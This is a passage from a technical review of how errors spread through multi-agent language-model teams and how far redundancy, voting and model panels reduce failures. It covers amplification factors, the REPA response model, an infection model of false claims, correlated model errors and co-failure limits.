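One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. Prompts, tools and the total computing budget were the same throughout, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

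Kim and colleagues define two amplification factors. The task-level factor is

*A*_task = *E*_team / *E*_single,

where *E* is the share of tasks that a system fails. It is above 1 if the team fails more often than a single agent. The trace-level factor estimates how much extra work arises from coordination failures, based on an analysis of the tokens in the records of each run. The table compares the two, with the task-level factor calculated from each architecture's average success rate.

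| Architecture | Tasks solved | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than these averages imply. Both estimates are far below the trace-level figures. Independent agents cannot have failed 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often.

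The figure of 17.2 also can't describe errors passing from one agent to another, since the independent agents exchanged no messages. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the lack of any check before the final step joins the outputs. Checking had a much smaller effect on their count of factual errors. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while the three designs with an orchestrator or a debate made 22.7% fewer on average. Despite making fewer factual errors, those three designs solved about as many tasks overall as the single agent.

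The task-level factor is the relevant one for an engineer who wants to know how often a system will fail. The trace-level factor did not significantly predict success by itself once the researchers controlled for other features of the system (*p* = 0.658). They concluded that efficiency and coordination overhead explain the differences between architectures better than error propagation does.

### When a team helps

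Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages in the table don't show. On financial analysis, the centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On the Minecraft tasks, independent agents lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Across all the benchmarks and team designs, the average effect was a loss of 0.3%.

Kim and colleagues read the records of runs to find out why. A financial question divides easily, so one agent can read the news while another searches company filings. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps that each depend on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages. The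 losses in Minecraft are therefore at least as much evidence of wasted effort as of spreading errors.

Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already did well, and adding agents usually lowered performance once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45%. As models improve, single agents will exceed that rate on more tasks, although harder tasks will replace those.

The researchers then built a statistical model to predict a configuration's success rate from the language model's capability, the task and the measures of coordination. Its cross-validated *R*² was 0.373, so it explained about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting. A much simpler version, based on little more than the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360. The detailed measures of coordination, including error amplification,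 added very little predictive power.

The full model was better at ranking architectures than at predicting success rates, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations. Its rankings were less accurate for three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web research. It predicted that the hybrid design would come first for all three, but the hybrid came first for none. Both Gemini models also solved more tasks as independent agents than as a single agent, although with the older models independent agents had done 35% worse than a single agent on the same benchmark.

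## Can the spread of an error be predicted in advance?

Kim and colleagues' model for ranking team designs relied on results from finished teams. An engineer who has yet to assemble a team would rather measure each agent and calculate from that how far an error would travel. Two models from 2026 attempt something like this for language-model agents. The first, REPA, measures how much each agent's output changes when its input goes wrong, and combines the measurements along the paths the messages take. It ranks situations well by how much an error will change the result, but estimates the size of the change poorly. The second treats a false claim like an infection and calculates how many connections a network can have before the claim spreads. It has not yet been tested on mistakes that agents make on their own.

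### Multiplying rates along a path

Engineers were combining measured error rates in this way long before language models. Hiller, Jhumka and Suri (2001), in *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software*, treat each software module as a closed box and define its error permeability as

*P* = Pr(error in the output | error in the input).

They estimate permeability by fault injection, and multiply the permeabilities along a path to get its weight. If a wrong limit got through the insurer's extractor 90% of the time and its decider 40% of the time, the path through both would have a weight of 0.36. Permeability depends on the kind of error and the module's workload, but not on how often errors occur. For example, the decider would let a smaller share of wrong limits through in a month of small claims. *EPIC* (2004), a later paper by the same researchers, averages each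 module's permeabilities and uses the averages to rank modules by risk, not as real probabilities.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, applied the same multiplication to a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. They falsified 346 figures in the first agent's output and ran an automatic check of the numbers at each of the three handoffs. The checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the false figures, so the predicted share that would survive all three was

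0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%.

In fact, 16.2% of the false figures reached the final report. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to rounding and changes of format, which hid some figures from the checks. But their results also show that the checks did not err independently, since a figure that escaped one check tended to escape the others. At least one check caught 76.9% of the false figures, so 23.1% got past all three, more than twice the predicted share. The final share was closer to the prediction because the agents dropped some of the false figures that no check had caught.

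### Measuring how each agent responds

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) and measures how much of an error gets through an agent, rather than how often errors get through. A team of agents performs each task twice, once normally and once with an error added to the input. A separate language model, the observer, compares the two runs at every agent and scores how far the inputs and the outputs differ, each from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the sources and irrelevance to the task. Because the normal run may contain errors too, the scores measure how much the added error changed the text, not how wrong the text is.

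REPA describes each agent with two equations:

*x*_in = *A f* + *e*_in

*x*_out = *M x*_in + *e*_out

Here *f* lists the changes in everything the agent receives, namely the added error and the messages from earlier agents. The input-assembly map *A* turns these into *x*_in, the change in the agent's whole input. The response map *M* turns *x*_in into *x*_out, the change in the agent's output. The terms *e*_in and *e*_out are the parts of those changes that the maps don't account for. With four scores, *M* is a four-by-four matrix, which can represent, for example, a tendency for factual errors in an agent's input to produce irrelevance in its output.

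Yu and colleagues fit *A* and *M* separately for each agent by ridge regression, which finds the numbers that best match the measurements while penalising large ones. They allow no negative numbers, so in this model a larger change in the input never leads to a smaller change in the output. To make a prediction, they measure the error only where it enters the team, then go through the agents in the order they run, feeding each agent's predicted change into the next. If the agents talk over several rounds, REPA treats every turn as a separate step, which turns the loop into a longer chain.

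### A worked example

With only one kind of error, each map reduces to a single number. Suppose the insurer's retriever, extractor and decider all read the customer's claim form, which contains an error of size 1. Their response gains, the single-number versions of *M*, are 0.9 for the retriever, 0.5 for the extractor and 0.8 for the decider. The retriever reads only the form. The extractor and the decider give a weight of one half each to the form and the previous agent's message.

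| Agent | Response gain | Output change if only the retriever gets the wrong form | Output change if all three get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Extractor | 0.5 | 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.225 | 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.475 |
| Decider | 0.8 | 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.225) = 0.09 | 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.475 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.59 |

Yu and colleagues call the first case localised exposure and the second common exposure. The agents are identical in both, but the same error changes the final decision more than six times as much under common exposure. Of this total effect of 0.59, 0.09 comes through the retriever, 0.10 enters at the extractor, and 0.40 goes straight to the decider. If the retriever were completely unaffected by the error, the total would still be 0.50.

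For a whole team, REPA adds up all the routes in one formula:

*ŷ* = *C* (*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*^*L*) *M B z*

From right to left, *z* is the measured error, *B* holds the weights with which the error directly enters each agent's input, and *M* now holds the response maps of all the agents. The identity matrix *I* covers routes with no handoff. *W* carries a change in one agent's output to the output of the next, so *W*² covers routes with two handoffs and *W*^*L* covers the longest routes. *C* picks out the final answer, and *ŷ* is the predicted change in it. In the example, the routes with no handoff, one handoff and two handoffs contribute 0.40, 0.10 and 0.09.

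The changes that the maps fail to explain travel along the same routes. If *y* is the measured change in the final answer, then

*y* − *ŷ* = *C* (*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*^*L*) (*M e*_in + *e*_out).

Suppose the retriever's output changes by 0.2 more than its map predicts. The extractor and the decider shrink this surprise to 0.02 by the end of the chain, but the same surprise in the decider's output would make the prediction wrong by the full 0.2. An engineer should therefore measure the last agent most carefully in a chain like this one. The formula holds for any pattern of surprises, but engineers have to test the system to find out whether the surprises are small.

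### Errors that one agent sees and errors that all see

Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen models in six workflows: a chain, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, rounds of feedback and a mesh. The main tests used HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from several Wikipedia passages.

Averaged over the six workflows, common exposure to a factual error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while localised exposure lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The largest model, with 122 billion parameters, gave the most correct answers in every workflow when nobody had tampered with the input, but common exposure still lowered its teams' accuracy by 21 to 33 points. The drop also depended on the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback workflow.

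Under localised exposure, the other agents still have the correct text and can outweigh the misled one. Under common exposure, an agent can notice the error only if it remembers the fact from training or spots a contradiction in the text. A team can therefore look robust or fragile depending on how many of its members receive the planted error directly, which helps explain why the tests in the previous section gave such different results.

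### How good are REPA's predictions?

To test REPA's predictions, Yu and colleagues fitted the maps on one set of questions and predicted the changes on another. They compared REPA with three simpler methods that predict the change in the final answer directly from the size of the added error. The simplest multiplies the error by a single gain, the second uses a separate gain for each kind of error, and the third, direct regression, also allows one kind of error to turn into another.

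The rank correlation in the table measures how well a method ranks the test conditions by how much the error changes the answer. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and measured scores. The ranges cover the three models.

| Method | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| One overall gain | 0.04 to 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.29 |
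| One gain per kind of error | 0.09 to 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.28 |
| Direct regression | 0.36 to 0.58 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| REPA | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

REPA's average rank correlation is 0.84, against 0.47 for direct regression. It is less accurate at predicting the size of a change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even the crudest method does only a little worse. A method that always predicted half of the true change would still rank the changes perfectly, so good ranking is compatible with poor size estimates. The rank correlation is also calculated from averages over many questions, which smooth out the variation between individual cases.

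Part of REPA's advantage in ranking probably comes from accounting for where the error enters and whether all the agents see it. The simpler methods lacked this information and fitted a single relation to all the points of entry together. In the insurer's example, they would have to give the same prediction for the case that ends at 0.09 and the case that ends at 0.59. A regression fitted separately for each point of entry would be a stronger baseline.

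The tests also don't show whether REPA can predict the behaviour of a team that nobody has run. Yu and colleagues fitted each agent's maps to measurements from a workflow, then predicted that same workflow's results on new questions. An engineer choosing between a chain and a mesh would need maps that remain valid when an agent moves from one to the other.

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, to see how well the results carry over to other subjects. Its 1,500 questions are divided equally among seven subjects, such as DNA, blockchain and the Roman Empire, and three existing sets of multi-step questions. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Its mean absolute error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. The DNA questions had both the best ranking and the smallest error. On photosynthesis the ranking was still good, at 0.82, but the error was 0.39. Yu and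 colleagues found that REPA's errors tended to be smaller on subjects where the model answered more questions correctly by itself. The model's accuracy is only a rough guide to REPA's error, though, because the model did equally well on DNA and the Roman Empire, yet REPA's error was 0.02 on DNA and 0.32 on the Roman Empire.

Yu and colleagues settled on about 100 paired measurements per agent after drawing samples of different sizes and checking how widely the estimated response varied. With 100 measurements, the range was 19 to 24% as wide as with five. Random sampling alone would give about 22%, because the range is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The result therefore shows how many measurements extra precision requires, but not that 100 are enough. The check also measured change by how many sentences two texts share, a simpler measure than the observer's scores.

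### Can the observer be trusted?

REPA's predictions and the results they are compared with both come from the observer, so a biased observer could make the model look better than it is. Yu and colleagues audited several candidate observers on 200 pairs of outputs, comparing their scores with the combined judgement of two other language models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, each given two different sets of instructions. This reference included no human judgements. They measured agreement with a coefficient that reaches 1 only if the scores are identical. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which they chose as the observer, scored 0.87 for factual errors but 0.60 for hallucinations. The reference models' own judgements were less consistent on faithfulness to sources.

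Yu and colleagues state that the audit does not validate the scores behind the rank correlations, which came from earlier prediction tests. In the audit, the observer graded each output separately and the researchers calculated the difference. In the prediction tests, the observer scored the difference directly. Its material also included a label describing the added error and an instruction not to treat the label as evidence. The label might still have made the observer more likely to find that error at every agent, which would make errors appear to travel more regularly than they do.

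A good ranking is still useful for deciding where to intervene. In one test, Yu and colleagues used REPA to select one agent and gave it retrieved evidence. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points compared with no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. Giving the same evidence to every agent used far more tokens and was clearly more accurate for only one of the three models. They did not test giving the evidence to one randomly chosen agent, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from REPA's choice. A related method, fitted separately, located a disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most.

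### The infection model

REPA needs measurements from every agent in a particular team. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, ask a more general question, which is whether a false claim that starts with one agent will spread or die out. They adapt the mathematics of epidemics and follow one claim through the network. At any moment, each agent is in one of four states:

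- susceptible, if it has not met the claim and holds no correction
- exposed, if it has received the claim but not repeated it
- infectious, if it uses the claim or passes it on as true
- corrected, if it has rejected the claim and still has the evidence against it.

A researcher can identify these states from the message record without deciding what an agent "believes". An exposed agent adopts the claim at rate σ or rejects it at rate ν. An infectious agent accepts a correction at rate γ. Agents can also check the claim before they encounter it, at rate *v*, and lose a correction, at rate ω.

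Two quantities summarise these rates when all agents are alike. The first is the susceptibility *q*, the chance that an exposure turns an agent into a spreader:

*q* = [ω / (*v* + ω)] × [σ / (σ + ν)].

The first bracket is the share of agents that hold no correction, and the second is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim rather than rejecting it. If agents adopt claims twice as fast as they reject them and never check in advance, *q* is 2/3. If they check in advance as fast as they lose corrections, half of them hold a correction at any time and *q* falls to 1/3. The second quantity, τ, is how much one infectious agent exposes each neighbour to the claim before it is corrected, so faster correction makes τ smaller.

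If every agent has *k* neighbours, the invasion factor is

*R*_err = *q* τ *k*.

It is the average number of new spreaders that each spreader creates while the claim is still rare, like the reproduction number of a disease. Above 1 the claim takes hold, and below 1 it dies out. For a network of unlike agents, Niu and colleagues build a matrix *K* with the entries

*K*_ij = *q*_i *T*_ij / γ_j,

where *T*_ij is the rate at which agent *j* exposes agent *i*, and 1/γ_j is the average time that *j* goes on spreading the claim. The invasion factor is then the spectral radius of *K*, its largest eigenvalue in absolute size, which gives extra weight to well-connected agents. The boundary at 1 is informative because *K* counts only new spreaders. In a similar model of how evaluators' preferences spread, Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, also counts each agent's influence on itself as 1, so the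 factor can never fall below 1.

### When accuracy and containment conflict

Cutting links would always lower *R*_err in this model, but agents also use links to compare answers. Niu and colleagues model this benefit as a vote in which each agent takes the majority of its own answer and those of its *k* neighbours, and every answer is independently right with the same probability *p*. If *p* is 65%, an agent with two neighbours is right about 72% of the time, and it needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. Agents that tend to make the same mistakes would need more neighbours, or might never reach 90%.

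The feasibility theorem combines the two requirements. Let *k** be the smallest number of neighbours that meets the accuracy target. In any network where every agent meets it,

*R*_err ≥ *q* τ *k**.

The spectral radius of a network's table of links is at least the average number of neighbours, which is at least the minimum. So if *q* τ *k** is 1 or more, no network of this kind can be both accurate enough and safe from a spreading claim. If it is less than 1, a connected network in which every agent has exactly *k** neighbours meets both requirements and has the lowest possible invasion factor, provided such a network exists.

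Niu and colleagues illustrate this with 32 agents, a τ of 0.12 and the figures above. An agent can have at most 31 neighbours and needs at least 16.

| Susceptibility *q* | Invasion factor with 16 neighbours | Numbers of neighbours that keep it below 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | Any | Accuracy alone decides the design |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | Up to 24 | 16 to 24 neighbours meet both requirements |
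| 2/3 | 1.28 | Up to 12 | No network meets both requirements |

The researchers chose these values for illustration and did not measure them. In the example, a fourfold difference in *q* determines whether every network is acceptable for the same team or none is. For real agents, *q* also varies with the claim. The teams that Xie and colleagues tested accepted credibly framed falsehoods far more readily than plain ones.

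The theorem also assumes that every extra link adds exposure. This suits agents that send their full messages to everyone they are connected to. If each agent instead has a fixed message budget *b* and divides it among its neighbours, an extra link weakens all the others. Niu and colleagues prove that in this case

*R*_err = *q b*,

whatever the shape of the network, as long as all agents are equally susceptible and each has someone to send to. With a budget of 1.8, for example, the three susceptibilities in the table give invasion factors of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, whether each agent has eight neighbours or thirty. A designer who wants to know whether a denser network is riskier therefore has to find out first whether more links will mean more messages.

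### Tests of the threshold

Niu and colleagues simulated the infection process 21,000 times on networks of 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven agents adopted the claim. The outbreak rate rose gradually with the invasion factor instead of jumping at 1. At a susceptibility of 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours, where the invasion factor is 0.64, and in 19.6% with 30 neighbours, where it is 1.20. At a susceptibility of 2/3, the rates were 26.6% with 16 neighbours and 58.4% with 30. In a small network, a claim can thus spread by chance when the factor is below 1, and often dies out when it is above 1. Under a fixed message budget, the outbreak rate at a susceptibility of 2/3 still varied between 15.8% and 28.2%, although the invasion factor was the same in every network. These simulations follow the model's own rules, so they do not test how language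 models behave.

In a test with a real model, the researchers connected six copies of grok-4.3 in three networks, in which each copy had two, four or five neighbours. They wrote 36 questions about fictional matters, each with two possible answers. Every copy had a private source that gave the right answer, with a stated reliability of between 74% and 90%. One copy started with the wrong answer and sent it to its neighbours as a report with a stated reliability of 80%. On average, 0.667 neighbours adopted the wrong answer when each copy had two neighbours, 1.333 when each had four and 1.667 when each had five.

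These averages follow directly from the set-up. In all 420 decisions, grok-4.3 chose the source with the higher stated reliability, or answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. Two of the six private sources had a reliability below 80%, so a third of the neighbours adopted the wrong answer, and the three averages are a third of two, four and five. A program that only compared the two reliabilities would have produced the same averages. On 12 of the questions, the researchers let the claim spread until it stopped. It reached 20% of the other copies in the sparsest network and 33% in both of the denser ones, where it reached every copy whose private source was less reliable than the claim's source.

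The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents when every link carries a full message. It cannot show how readily a language model adopts a false claim without a reliability figure attached. Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a controlled test of instruction-following. The feasibility theorem depends on how susceptible real teams are, which remains unmeasured.

### Does susceptibility stay constant?

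The simple form of the invasion factor assumes that an agent is equally likely to adopt a claim from one neighbour whether it has three neighbours or thirty. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that a comparable response varied widely. They showed a small language model, Mistral 7B, a political post and told it how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, and the model decided whether to share it too. When two of ten contacts had shared a post, the model shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the same proportion, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared a post, the model shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the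 time.

Baumann and Starnini then used these measurements to predict what would happen in networks of 1,000 such agents. An agent decides again each time another of its contacts shares the post. If *f*(*m*, *k*) is the chance that it shares when *m* of its *k* contacts have done so, the chance that it has shared by that point is

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)].

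An existing theory of cascades on networks closely predicted the results of the full simulations when given the measured responses. The predictions failed when the researchers replaced those responses with an average that ignored the number of contacts. In the network with the most uneven connections, the predicted share of agents reached by a post was then off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points.

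This is a clearer success than REPA's, because Baumann and Starnini measured agents outside the network and then predicted the network's behaviour, including the size of each cascade. But their task was much easier. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurements covered everything that could affect their decisions. An agent in a working team reads long messages that differ every time, and nobody can measure its response to all of them.

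The results also point to a danger that the invasion factor misses because it describes a claim that is still rare. In the two better-connected networks, a post that started with few agents usually stayed small. Once the share of agents that started with it passed a tipping point, somewhere between 6% and 21%, it spread to at least half of the network. A false claim that would not spread through a team from one agent might therefore spread widely if it starts with many at once, as happens when they all read the same faulty document.

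### What each model needs to observe

Some methods estimate the risk before any agent has written a word. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, use only the agents' role descriptions, the task and the topology. Their method, HalluProp, learns from labelled earlier runs to estimate the chance *π* that an agent makes an error of its own and the chance *t* that it takes over an error from another agent. For an agent with a single sender, whose own risk is *h*_sender, the total risk is

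*h* = 1 − (1 − *π*)(1 − *t h*_sender),

and each further sender adds another factor of the same form. If the insurer's decider errs by itself 10% of the time and takes over half of the extractor's errors, which occur in 20% of cases, its total risk is 19%. The formula treats these causes as independent. In tests on general-knowledge, mathematical and medical questions, HalluProp gave a failing agent a higher risk than a sound one 84.6% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

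In HalluProp, a wrong sender can only increase the receiver's risk. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) also allows for agents that correct a wrong message or spoil a right one. For each message, its method estimates the effect on the receiver if the sender is right and the effect if the sender is wrong, then weights the two by the estimated chance of each case. On the same measure, it separated wrong final answers from right ones about 5 percentage points better than a method that used only the last agent's text. But it needs the receiver's reply to judge how the receiver used the message, so it works only after the run. The insurer can use it to decide which payments to review, but not to choose a design before the system is built.

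| Model | What it needs | When it gives an answer | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluProp (Lin and colleagues) | Role descriptions, task, topology and labelled earlier runs | Before the agents exchange messages | Errors have independent causes, and a wrong sender never lowers the risk |
| Infection model (Niu and colleagues) | Rates of adoption, rejection and correction, and the amount of messaging | Before anyone builds the team, if the rates are known | Susceptibility does not depend on the number of neighbours |
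| REPA (Yu and colleagues) | Every agent's inputs and outputs in about 100 paired runs | Before a new error spreads through a team already measured | Changes add up and grow in proportion to the error |
| Method of Ganguly and colleagues | The complete record of the run, and labelled earlier runs | After the run | The effects of separate messages add up |

None of these models needs access to an agent's parameters, so in principle they can all handle opaque components. REPA does need the text that each agent reads and writes. The insurer could record this text in its own pipeline, but another company's agent may return only its final reply. The insurer would also have to repeat the paired runs whenever a provider updated one of the agents' models.

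## Does redundancy protect against AI failures?

Redundancy usually lowers the failure rate, but by much less than the textbook calculation suggests, because AI models tend to go wrong on the same inputs. Engineers have long built backups into aircraft and railway signals, and with AI components a backup may require only a few more calls to a model. If the insurer cannot predict how far an extractor's mistake will spread, it could run three extractors on every policy and use whichever limit at least two of them return.

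### Three components and a vote

Suppose each extractor misreads 10% of policies and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two extractors err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The vote cuts the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%, and nine extractors would cut it to 0.09%. These figures leave out failures of the voting software.

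Independence is the doubtful assumption. The common-cause fraction is the share of a component's failures that strike all the components at once, for one shared reason. If it is a quarter, all three extractors fail together on 2.5% of policies. To keep its overall failure rate at 10%, each extractor must then fail independently on 7.7% of the rest. The majority is wrong on

0.025 + 0.975 × (3 × 0.077² × 0.923 + 0.077³) = 0.041,

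or 4.1% of policies. More extractors now bring little benefit, since nine of them would still fail on 2.5%, nearly thirty times the figure for independent errors. Against the outdated policy the vote is useless, because every extractor receives the same wrong document and copies the same €5,000.

### Independently written programs

The classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently used human programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program decides from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all of them on a million more. Six versions never failed, and even the worst succeeded more than 99% of the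 time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, some programmers remembered only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, that put three points on a straight line. The shared faults appeared at both universities. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered is that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They concluded that voting may improve reliability less than independence predicts, and warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Some advocates of the method criticized the experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight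 & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same geometry mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by several companies' agents.

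Voting still reduced the average failure rate, from 387 per million tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 68% never failed. The remaining trios averaged 416 failures each and none had more than 419, so nearly all of them seem to have failed on the same few hundred inputs.

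*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested redundancy in shorter programs by having twelve models solve 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request made much less difference than changing the model. The programs' failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem permits, where a backup would be most useful.

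### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on a much larger scale. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

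Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since any model that lacks the correct answer is more likely to pick a plausible wrong option. Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture also agreed more often. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that holds as models improve, a backup model will make fewer mistakes but will be less likely to disagree when the main model is wrong.

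Shared errors weaken checking as well as voting. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Panels of several models are a common remedy for the quirks of a single grader. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

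*n*_eff = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) *φ*].

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a *φ* of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated vote counting, such as giving accurate judges more weight, reliably recovered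 at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Ambiguity explains only a small part of the overlap in the judges' errors. People disagreed about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 votes.

### The co-failure ceiling

Kohli's formula and the leaderboard figures both compare models two at a time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that the limit on a pool of models depends on something else, its co-failure rate, the share of inputs on which every member is wrong. Many systems combine models by selecting one member's answer. A router sends each question to the model that seems best suited to it, a vote picks the most popular answer, and a cascade asks a cheap model first and turns to an expensive one if the answer looks doubtful.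 If every member is wrong, any answer they select is wrong too. Their accuracy therefore cannot exceed

1 − β,

where β is the co-failure rate. The limit does not apply to a system that can produce a new answer, as the later agents did in the question-answering chains of Jamshidi and colleagues.

Chen also proves that with three or more models, the models' error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine β. The table shows this for two imaginary pools of three models, each answering 100 yes-or-no questions.

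| Number of questions, out of 100 | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Each pair of models is wrong together | 3 | 3 |
| Exactly one model is wrong | 12 | 21 |
| Exactly two models are wrong | 9 | 0 |
| All three models are wrong | 0 | 3 |
| A perfect router is right | 100 | 97 |
| A majority vote is right | 91 | 97 |

The correlation between any two models is 0.22 in both pools, and Kohli's formula gives both pools 2.1 effective votes. A perfect router could answer every question correctly in pool A but only 97 in pool B. Majority voting does better in pool B, because the shared errors in pool A always involve two models, which is enough to win the vote. A low co-failure rate therefore means that at least one model usually has the right answer, but the others may outvote it.

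### How often every model fails

Chen measured how often 67 AI models from 21 providers all failed the same problem in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicts 2.1%, and a version fitted to every pair separately predicts 2.3%. The prediction is exact for pools of two AI models but falls further short as the pool grows.

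A common cause would produce this pattern. If a share π of the problems defeats every model, and each model fails independently on a share α of the others, then the co-failure rate of *m* models is

β = π + (1 − π) α^*m*.

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves π untouched. This is the insurer's example again, with a π of 2.5%.

With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.0% and 8.1%. Some of the 17 may also reflect errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, which misjudged wordy answers in an earlier version of the analysis. All 18 models tested failed on 5 of 63 difficult programming problems, which are graded by running the code.

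The question format made a large difference to how often every model failed. On 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one of the 52 models tested got each question right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of them and asked for written answers, every model failed on the same 10 (12.7%). Guessing probably explains much of the difference. When dozens of models choose from a short list of options, at least one is almost certain to pick the right answer, but a router has no basis for preferring a lucky guess. A panel of five language models graded the written answers, and the graders may also share errors.

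The insurer's extractors write out a figure, so the results for written answers are the better guide. Before building anything, the insurer could run several candidate models on a few hundred old claims with known limits and count the claims that all of them get wrong. The remaining claims, which at least one model gets right, set the highest accuracy a vote or router could reach. If that is barely above the best model's accuracy, neither would be worth its cost.

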